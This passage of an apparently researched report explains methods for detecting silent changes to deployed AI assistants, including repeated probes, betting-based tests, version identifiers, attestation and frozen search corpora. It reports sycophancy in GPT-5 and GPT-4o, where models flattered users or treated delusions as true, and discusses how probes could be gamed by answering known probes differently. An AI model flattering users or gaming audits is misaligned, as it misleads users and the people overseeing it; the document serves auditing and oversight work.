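In a newer comparison, Kirgis and colleagues tested a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. They used 14 opening messages, many from a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded each reply for helpful behaviour, such as contradicting a false statement or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

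In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, weighted by strength. By early October this had reversed, and helpful behaviour was roughly ten times as common as harmful behaviour. The August results came from an earlier project that used the same prompts. GPT-4o's API results stayed about the same between the two dates, which is evidence against a change in method as the cause of the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because research assistants who graded the October conversations found helpful behaviour only 2.6 times as common as harmful behaviour.

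OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias for the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI never promised to keep its behaviour constant. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the weights, the instructions or something else changed. Their test also had no answer key, and an assistant that contradicts delusional users more often may be no better at answering factual questions, such as what year a bridge opened.

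### Detecting a change by asking again

An outsider who can't inspect an assistant can still ask it the same questions repeatedly. The basic method has four steps:

1. Write a fixed set of questions, called probes, and store several answers to each, together with the date, the interface and the settings.
2. Later, put the same probes to the assistant in the same way.
3. Turn every answer into a number or a label, such as its length or whether it is correct, and compare the old distribution with the new one.
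4. Declare a change if the difference exceeds a threshold set in advance.

Kaplan recommends a null test before any comparison over time. Like Ning and Li's repeats with the same index, the test compares two samples from an unchanged system to show how much apparent drift is noise. In Kaplan's experiments with two small open models, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

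For the third step, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured features of the text such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. They had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, as well as news stories and tweets. To compare two sets of texts on one feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

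D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of old texts with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) is the same share for new texts. If 30% of the old answers and 55% of the new ones have at most 40 words, D is at least 0.25. The method can tell models apart, but for a truthfulness test the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers are more informative than style.

The fourth step becomes harder with every additional check. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily checks is

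1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. To keep the overall rate at 5% over 30 checks, the tester would allow only 0.17% for each. Dima and colleagues use the same correction when they compare many features at once. The correction makes each check less sensitive. It also requires the tester to fix the number of checks in advance, so someone who wants to monitor an assistant indefinitely needs another method.

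### A test based on betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that allows any number of checks. It treats the evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the system has changed. The gambler starts with one unit. For each probe, a scoring rule gives the old answer a score b and the new answer a score b′, both between 0 and 1. The wealth W then changes by a factor:

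Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

The function φ is a small neural network that determines the bet. It learns from the earlier probes which scores have become rarer, and it must set each bet before it receives the next pair of answers. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. At ε = 0, the tester is checking for any change in the distribution of scores.

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make the expected wealth exceed one. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the tester checks.

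The invented fall from 400 to 380 correct answers shows how this works. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong or declined one as 0, and let φ(1) = 0.1 and φ(0) = −0.1. Each answer that changed from correct to incorrect then multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each change in the other direction multiplies it by 0.8. If there were 20 losses and no gains, the wealth would grow to 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, and the tester would raise an alarm. If there were 60 losses and 40 gains, evenly mixed, it would end at

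1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

That is below 20, so there would be no alarm, even though the score fell by the same four points. At this rate of losses and gains, the gambler would need about 740 questions on average to reach 20. These calculations are also optimistic, because a real φ has to learn how to bet during the test.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on toxic language rather than truthfulness. They removed the safety training of three open models in small steps, producing ten altered versions of each, and compared every version with its original. The test detected most changes within hundreds of prompts. It detected almost 80% of the changes in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 prompts. When the model had not changed, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. That estimate comes from only 24 repetitions per model, so the mathematical guarantee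 is stronger evidence.

The method also needs new answers from both systems for each round. A provider may stop offering the old version after replacing it, so the tester has to store many of that version's answers while it is still running.

### Probes that sit on a near-tie

A tester who only wants to know whether something has changed can use much cheaper checks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses the near-ties that cause run-to-run variation. A few prompts have such a near-tie at the first token, so repeated runs at temperature 0 sometimes begin with one token and sometimes with another. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which every run begins with the same token.

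To find such prompts, which they call border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send very short prompts three times each and keep those that yield more than one output. They select five and record 50 outputs for each as a reference. A later check needs only three outputs per prompt, or 15 one-token answers in total. The difference between the old and new distributions is the total variation distance:

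TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of token x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no token. If two tokens each made up half of the reference and one of them now appears three times out of three, the distance is 0.5.

This can happen by chance. With an unbroken tie, three outputs agree in a quarter of cases. They would agree for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks, so Chauvin and colleagues average over several prompts.

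They tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts, and it reached an AUC of 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model receives a higher distance than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The best earlier method that also needs only the text of the answers reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

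The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so an AUC doesn't provide it. With hourly checks, even a 1% rate would mean about 88 false alarms a year, so in the field Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints (each is one model offered by one company through an API) for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

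Some APIs also report the probability that the model gave to each token, which makes detection even cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two of the hosting companies replied that they could not share details, and one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. A tester who uses an open model through a hosting company can't assume that it is more stable than a closed one.

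These methods are almost too sensitive for tracking truthfulness. Border inputs detected a single step of further training with an AUC of 0.87, though such a step would probably alter few factual answers. A detected change is a reason to repeat the truthfulness test, but it does not show that the score has changed.

Changes that affect only a few requests are harder to detect. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, a check with 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, if each request had been routed independently. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a related case in which a host secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs the advertised model on a local computer and counts the answers that this model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most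 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but it was zero in one setting. The method requires the model's weights, so it can't check the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

A model's reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and obedience looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same trained model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. These questions did not test factual accuracy, but if a provider lowered the reasoning effort, a change from an earlier update could similarly become visible. Probes should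 therefore use the same reasoning setting as the truthfulness test and, where possible, a second one.

### Probing an assistant that searches

The experiments with these methods all used models without web search. Search creates a difficulty that more probes can't remove:

| What has changed | Alarm with search off? | Alarm with search on? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or general instructions | Yes | Yes |
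| Search component | No | Yes |
| Web pages, index or ranking | No | Yes |

The table assumes a change large enough to detect. Its last two rows are the same, so an alarm that occurs only with search on could come from either a change to the provider's search software or index drift. A tester who leaves search off to avoid index drift will also miss changes to the search software.

Switching search off may also change the provider's instructions or the model, as with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Search. In some products, search cannot be switched off. Probes based on border inputs also require control over the temperature, which public chatbots generally do not offer.

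The timing of a change is some evidence of its cause. Cited sources change little overnight but a great deal over ten weeks, so if answers to many unrelated questions change overnight and stay changed, an update to the assistant is a more likely cause than gradual changes to web pages. But a search engine can also revise its ranking overnight, and a slow change over two months could have either cause.

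If an assistant shows its search queries, the first query of each run is more useful. The model writes this query before seeing any results, so index drift can't affect it. If the distribution of first queries changes and the tester has allowed for changes in the date, the cause is probably the model, its instructions or its routing. Detecting such a change in ChatGPT takes many repeated runs, because its queries nearly always vary between runs. The check doesn't cover what the search component does with the query afterwards.

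### When the provider knows the probes

Probing works only if the provider treats the probes like any other questions. A provider that knows the probes can store the old answers and return them, or train new versions to give the same answers. The probes would then show no change while the answers to other questions drift. Abraham and Bucknall raise this as a risk of any fixed set of public probes, not as something they observed. Border inputs look especially easy to recognise, because few users send an isolated fragment of a word at temperature 0.

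Keeping the probes private and replacing them regularly makes this harder. But a probe is useful only if the tester has the old system's answer to it, which the tester can't collect after the update. The tester therefore has to ask the assistant a large set of questions at the start and use a different part of the set for each check.

Contracts can also be an obstacle. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. A tester who monitors an assistant without permission may lose access and be unable to compare later answers with the stored ones.

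## Version identifiers that tie a score to a system

Testing an assistant from outside can only suggest that something has changed, but the provider usually knows what it altered. If each answer came with an identifier for the configuration that produced it, a tester could compare the identifiers from March and June. Providers already publish identifiers such as model names and dated search tool versions, but each covers only part of the deployed system.

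### Bound and unbound scores

Ristea and Mavroudis define what an identifier has to do. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that identifier i leads to on observation c, for example one request from one user at one moment. The identifier is stable over a context C if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is the same configuration each time. A context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. The name "GPT-4o" may have been stable for one paying ChatGPT user during one afternoon, but it was not stable for all users in April 2025.

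A claim about a system is bound if its identifier still leads to a configuration, and leads to the same one throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise the claim is unbound. Suppose a tester reports in March that "this assistant answers 80% of the 500 questions correctly". This means both that some configuration scored 80% in March and that people who use the assistant under that name later, say in June, reach the same configuration. If the second part is false, the score may still describe the March system accurately, but nobody can use the name to find that system again. A bound score can also be wrong, for example if the tester used a faulty answer key.

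A score can fail to match any single version of the system, even on the day of the test. If the provider is running a trial that sends half of the questions to a version that scores 84% and half to one that scores 76%, the combined score of 80% is wrong for both versions.

A file's hash is stable because it is computed from the file's contents. A DOI, the identifier printed on journal articles, is stable because publishers and a registry commit to keeping it pointed at the same article. A pinned version of a hosted model is like a DOI because its stability depends on the provider's promise. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers give outsiders no way to check this promise.

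### OpenAI's system_fingerprint

The most detailed identifier that Ristea and Mavroudis found is system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI's API returns with an answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. Every request came from the same account in the United States and used the same prompt and seed, with temperature 0. The first two names in the table are aliases, and the others are pinned versions.

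| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

If pᵢ is the share of the i-th code, two answers picked at random from the two months have the same code with probability Σ pᵢ². This can't be higher than the share of the commonest code, because

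Σ pᵢ² ≤ p_max × Σ pᵢ = p_max

Two randomly chosen gpt-4.1 answers therefore have the same code at most 7.2% of the time. For the steadiest pinned version, the figure is at most 18.8%. A tester who treated each different code as a different system would usually conclude that two answers came from different systems.

It is less clear what a new code means. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. According to the guide, the code changes when the user changes request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which it might do a few times a year. OpenAI does not say which component produced a particular new code. Dozens of codes in two months don't fit "a few times a year", so the practice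 has probably changed since 2023.

One likely explanation is that different groups of servers return different codes at the same time. A developer's log in the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique* shows two codes in four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the codes alternate and drift, but their published totals cover the whole two months and don't show how much each contributed.

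Their evidence does not fully support their further conclusion that the results undermine the assumption that a pinned name leads to a consistent configuration. They define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but they compared the codes, not the answers. Two servers that add numbers in a different order might return different codes and equally truthful answers. A new code therefore doesn't show that either the weights or the truthfulness score has changed.

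A matching code is not conclusive either. In an OpenAI demonstration, five requests for a short news item about Mars used the same seed and temperature 0. All five answers carried the same code, but there were four different texts among them.

The codes seem to identify model versions. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the pinned version it pointed to at the time according to OpenAI's documentation. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 with its pinned version. No other pair of names shared any codes. A tester who had saved the codes from gpt-4o could therefore have worked out which pinned version had answered, if someone had also collected codes for the pinned versions.

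This use won't last, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and omitted it from the Responses API, the interface it recommends for new applications with web search. A developer in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the same has happened to the seed setting. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra also accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, which rules out the two cheapest methods for detecting a change.

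### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether the public could connect a provider's published evaluations to the systems it serves. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The table shows the results most relevant to tying a score to a system.

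| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation describes a version that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A public list shows where each alias currently points | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Outsiders can match an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| The provider discloses the exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

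OpenAI's report on its GPT-5 safety tests calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not state which API version produced which result. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when a report names the exact version, users must rely on the provider's word that the API still serves it with the same filters and instructions.

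These reports concern safety rather than truthfulness. Nonetheless, a truthfulness score published under "gpt-5-main" would leave readers with the same problem.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so the study does not measure how far two raters would agree. The zeros are more reliable than the overall totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched archived pages and technical documentation for counterexamples to each one. Some other counts are less certain. For example, the paper gives the number of providers that document changes in a version's behaviour as four in one place and three in another. The scores also reflect only what outsiders can see, so a provider that keeps complete internal records but publishes none of them would score zero.

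OpenAI provides a partial link between its API and ChatGPT. According to its changelog, the API name chat-latest points to the latest model available in ChatGPT for paying users. The changelog lists updates on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. These were 43, 62 and 48 days apart, so two tests three months apart would have spanned one or two updates. Testers can see from the entries when the model changed, but the entries don't name a pinned version to return to. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions, search and filters to the model.

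### The parts an identifier would have to cover

For an assistant that searches, an adequate identifier has to cover at least six parts.

| Part | What the identifier should give | What providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A pinned version or a hash | Pinned versions, often without a way to check them |
| System prompt | A version number or a hash of the text | API testers can save their own; chatbots add instructions out of sight |
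| Search tool | A dated version | Anthropic dates its tool; OpenAI recommends an undated name |
| Search index | The date and region of the index | Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's search guide gives an index date |
| Routing | The system that handled this request | None of the nine providers reports it with the answer |
| Filters | A version number, and whether a filter acted | All nine publish content policies for the whole service, not for each version |

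The identifier should list the version of each part of the system separately. A model name can stay the same when the prompt or the search tool changes, while a single code for everything, like system_fingerprint, can change because of a small numerical difference on one server. With separate entries, a tester could see, for example, that the search tool had changed between March and June but the weights and the prompt had not.

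The identifier also has to accompany each answer, because different requests can reach different systems. Suppose that in March 450 of the 500 questions went to system A, which answered 369 correctly (82%), and 50 went to system B, which answered 31 correctly (62%). Together they give the familiar 400 correct answers, or 80%. If the provider sent 30% of the questions to system B in June, the expected score would be

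0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 62% = 76%

The score would fall by four points even though neither system had changed. If every answer carried an identifier, the tester could calculate a score for each system and see that only the share of answers coming from each had changed.

A provider can identify a prompt without revealing it by publishing a hash of the prompt plus some random text, which would prevent anyone from confirming a guess at the prompt. Testers would see when the prompt changed, and the provider could later show both texts to an auditor, who would check that they produced the published hash. Testers could not tell from the hash whether the provider had only corrected a spelling mistake or had instructed the assistant to decline more often.

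### Dated search tools

Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists three versions, each with a date in its name. The version of 5 March 2025 loads every search result into the text that Claude reads. The version of 9 February 2026 lets Claude write and run a short program to filter the results first. The version of 18 March 2026 adds a setting that controls which results the API returns to the developer. A tester who uses the oldest version in March and the newest in June may therefore give the model different text to read, even if the search engine returns identical pages.

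OpenAI has also had a dated version of its web search tool. The title of the forum thread *New search tool?* mentions web_search_2025_08_26 alongside the undated web_search, and a developer complains in the thread that the API changelog had not announced it. OpenAI's current guide, *Web search*, recommends web_search for new applications and describes how it differs from the older preview tool, but gives no dated version.

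A tool's name may also mean something different at another host. Microsoft's web_search tool for OpenAI's models on Azure uses Bing. Chen and Koudas found almost no overlap between the pages that OpenAI's search returned and Bing's top results. The two hosts may still search the same index, because Microsoft's service for AI models may rank pages differently from the public Bing website. But a tester who switches hosts can't assume that the search has stayed the same.

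The dates refer to the software that connects the model to the search engine. Anthropic describes the search results as real-time, so the tool dated March 2025 still searches today's web. Each result can include a date, but it shows when the website was last updated, not when the search engine copied the page.

In November 2026 OpenAI released configurations for clinical questions, such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare. Each pairs a model with its own harness, the software that surrounds the model. When the model searches, it uses a dedicated index of medical sources. Each name covers the model, the harness and the choice of index, but the announcement gives no date for the index's contents.

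### What an index date would and would not fix

Suppose a provider reported that an answer came from its index of 1 March, and the same test scored lower in June. If the reported date had changed, index drift would be a possible cause. If it was still 1 March, the tester could rule out a newer index, assuming the label was accurate. The date would help because an outside probe can't separate index drift from a change to the search software.

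The date would not let the tester search the March index again. Search engines replace old copies of pages with new ones, so if the provider has not kept the March index, the label identifies something that no longer exists. In the notation of Ristea and Mavroudis, the identifier then leads to ⊥ ("no configuration").

A search index with a single date can contain pages from different dates. An index labelled 1 March may contain a newspaper's front page from that morning and a local history society's page from January. The tester would need the stored pages to know which text the assistant could have read.

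Even if the provider had kept every page from March, a newer ranking program could order them differently. Results also depend on the search location, which both Anthropic and OpenAI let developers set to a city, region or country.

OpenAI's search tool fetches live content by default and can use live feeds for sport, weather and finance. The external_web_access setting can limit the tool to cached and indexed results, but OpenAI's guide gives no date for the cache and describes no way to request an older one. The setting can therefore reduce the sources of change in a test, but the documents can still change between runs.

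### Hashes, signed hardware reports and proofs

A provider's label is only as reliable as the provider. Three techniques could give outsiders stronger evidence.

| Technique | What it can show | Whom or what one must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two files are identical | A host to run the file that the hash names | Keeping old versions available |
| Signed hardware report | A particular configuration produced an answer | The chip maker, and the provider's initial set-up | Special hardware, engineering and key management |
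| Cryptographic proof | An answer follows from a committed model and input | The mathematics and its implementation | Much more computation for each answer |

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest identifier in their sample, and say that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served files are identical to the tested ones. However, a tester who only sends requests must still trust the host, because they can ask for the deployment with the same hash but can't see which file the server loads. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the package, so if the packaged assistant calls a search engine, the search results can change while the hash stays the same.

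Signed hardware reports, known as attestation, reduce this dependence. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. When the system starts, the provider commits to the weights and the serving configuration by fixing hashes of them.
2. The hardware issues a signed report that links this configuration to a key inside the protected area.
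3. The system signs each answer with that key.
4. The tester checks the signature and compares the report with the one from the original test.

The tester never sees the weights or the prompt, but any change to the committed configuration produces a different report, even if the provider has trained a new version to repeat the old answers to known probes. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore prefer attestation where a provider has a reason to conceal changes, for example after a regulator has approved a system. But attestation requires the provider's cooperation and fails if the provider controls the whole process. They also point out that the key management it needs does not yet exist for AI systems.

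A cryptographic proof replaces trust in hardware with a mathematical check. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. For a given question, it produces a proof that the committed model generated the answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without learning the weights. Such proofs can also establish narrower facts, such as that certain settings stayed within stated limits. Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe these proofs as a subject of active research.

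Web search limits all three techniques. A protected processor can sign the pages that a search engine sent it, but the signature doesn't prove that the engine searched the March index or ranked pages as it did in March. Verifying those steps would require the search engine to attest its own index and ranking program. The techniques also don't check whether an answer is true. If the assistant says that the bridge opened in 1896 and the correct year is 1894, a valid signature only identifies the system that made the mistake.

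### When a pinned version disappears

A pinned version can be stable until the provider shuts it down. The identifier then no longer leads to a configuration, so it no longer ties the score to a system. OpenAI set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4o-search-preview and its smaller counterpart, two models built for search. It shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026. Mustahsan and colleagues had used o4-mini as the grader in their study of run-to-run variation, so repeating their grading through OpenAI's API now requires a different model.

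Retirement dates differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 on 15 September 2025, but Bedrock served it for another eleven months. A tester may therefore be able to rerun a model on another host after its developer has withdrawn it.

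Moving a test to another platform to keep using a particular model can change other parts of the system. The Google-managed version of Google Cloud's Claude service offers only the oldest of Anthropic's three search tools. Someone who moved a test there might have to replace the search tool, and could then no longer attribute a different score to the model alone.

### Rules for disclosure and retesting

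Even a good identifier only tells a tester that a system has changed. Someone still has to decide which changes require a new test. Laws often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies if a benchmark result moves beyond a set threshold, refusals change markedly, or the system gains a dangerous capability. The provider would have to repeat the full evaluation.
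- A drift trigger applies if answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies if the provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule or similar part. The provider would have to log the change publicly within a fixed period.

They present their thresholds only as illustrations. A useful threshold for truthfulness depends on how much the score varies between runs. In the earlier example of 500 questions with 80 random changes between runs, the score typically moves by 1.8 points with no change to the system. More than half of such comparisons would show a change of more than one point, so a provider using that threshold would have to use more questions, repeat the runs or accept a higher threshold.

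The component trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a score. It would have covered the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code, which Anthropic's evaluations did not at first flag as harmful. But the drift trigger would still be necessary, because a provider can't log a fault it hasn't noticed, such as a routing error. For an assistant with search, the rule would also have to specify whether a refreshed index counts as a changed retrieval system. Counting it could add entries to the log every hour, but excluding it could leave out one of the main reasons a truthfulness score changes.

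OpenAI has already published one notice of this kind voluntarily. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it announced a fix for a fault that had impaired the models' understanding of images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A tester with text-only questions could reasonably have decided not to rerun theirs.

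Providers have good reasons to change systems quickly. Ristea and Mavroudis cite maintenance, safety improvements, managing computing capacity and gradual releases. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and having to complete a full evaluation before every change could have delayed the withdrawal. The component trigger would have let OpenAI act first and report afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall still expect resistance, because fixed thresholds would raise costs, expose companies to more audits and leave them less room for silent updates.

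Developers also have some reason to keep the text of filter rules and prompts secret. People could use a published filter rule to word a harmful request so that it passes, and competitors can copy a carefully written prompt. These are much weaker reasons to withhold the date of a change, which reveals little and would let testers know when to run the questions again.

A disclosure rule would help less if providers could forbid outsiders from testing what they disclose. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for non-commercial testers who act in good faith, publish their methods and notify the provider within a set period. If that notice came before a truthfulness test, the provider could treat the tester's questions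 differently.

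## Frozen document collections

The date of a search index is of little use once nobody can search that index any more. A tester who wants the same documents in June as in March has to keep the documents. A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of documents with its own search tool, which the model uses in place of the live web. Setting one up takes five steps:

1. Choose the documents and save their text. For the question about the bridge, they might include the history society's page, which gives 1894, and the travel site, which gives 1896.
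2. Build an index of the saved text.
3. Fix the retriever, which is the program that ranks the indexed documents for each query, and its settings, such as how many results it returns.
4. Give the model a search tool, which takes a query and returns a ranked list, and usually a fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the saved page.
5. Run the model on the test questions with these tools and no other access to the web.

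The fetch tool has to return the saved page because the live page may have changed or no longer exist. In the score formula, a frozen corpus keeps the index I constant, and the search results don't depend on when the test is run. The other inputs can still vary.

### Finding documents for 830 questions

The most detailed example is *BrowseComp-Plus*, whose first version appeared in August 2025 and conference version in July 2026. It draws on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which come with answers but no documents, so Chen, Ma and colleagues had to find pages that support each answer.

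OpenAI's model o3 was given each question and its answer and told to search the web for evidence of every clue. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. The answer is a text on the science of bread making. The evidence is the text itself, a college's staff page and a researcher's CV.

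For 124 questions, o3 supplied no usable evidence. The team dropped another 137 because it could not download at least one of the pages. In some of these cases, o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and decided whether a person could answer the whole question from them. If the evidence fell short, they searched for more for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed. When the group discussed a random sample of each student's work, agreement was above 80%.

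A collection of only supporting documents would make the search too easy. Chen and colleagues therefore added hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but do not support the answer. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones. They then searched Google for each simpler question and saved up to 100 results. After they removed duplicates, the collection held 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 supporting documents and 76 hard negatives.

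The method leaves out some kinds of question. About a third of the original questions are missing, including 42 that required distances from Google Maps. The collection may also favour pages that o3 finds easily, and o3 is one of the models that Chen and colleagues later tested. They acknowledge this possible bias but point out that the students edited or replaced many of the documents.

### Changing only the retriever

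When an assistant searching the live web wrongly answers that a bridge opened in 1896, a tester often can't tell whether the search missed a history society's page with the correct year or the model failed to use it. With a frozen corpus, the tester can replace either the retriever or the model while keeping everything else the same.

Chen and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 graded as correct.

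| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain from the better retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
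| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

The better retriever more than doubled the accuracy of five of these models. Within each row, the weights, instructions and documents were the same, so the retriever must account for most of the gain. Chen and colleagues give one score per combination, without repeat runs, but the gains are several times larger than the run-to-run variation that other studies of agents have measured.

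Keeping the retriever fixed makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the model. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B found similar shares of the supporting documents over a run (51% and 53%), but gpt-oss-120B answered 43% of the questions correctly and Opus 4 only 36%. Much of that difference in accuracy probably comes from how the models used the documents they found.

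Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, so that it did not have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly. It had failed on 64.6% of the questions with the better retriever, so supplying the documents eliminated about nine tenths of its failures. The students confirmed that the documents contain the answers to the 54 questions it still got wrong, so these were errors of reasoning.

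The retriever accounts for only part of the nine tenths, because the model writes the queries and decides when to stop searching. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a single query, BM25 placed only 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five. When the models wrote their own queries, GPT-5 found 62% of the supporting documents through BM25 over a whole run, while Qwen3-32B found 3%. GPT-5 searched 23 times per question on average and Qwen3-32B less than once. Truncating the documents also lowered accuracy. When GPT-4.1 could fetch whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

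The effects of model and retriever don't simply add up. Let A(M, R) be the accuracy of model M with retriever R. For two models and two retrievers,

interaction = [A(M₁, R₂) − A(M₁, R₁)] − [A(M₂, R₂) − A(M₂, R₁)]

The interaction is zero if one model leads the other by the same margin with both retrievers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interaction is 17.5 − 9.6, or about 8 points. Pro leads by 3.5 points with BM25, but Flash leads by 4.3 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Someone using these scores to choose between the two models would pick a different one depending on the retriever, even with the same questions and documents.

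### Larger and older collections

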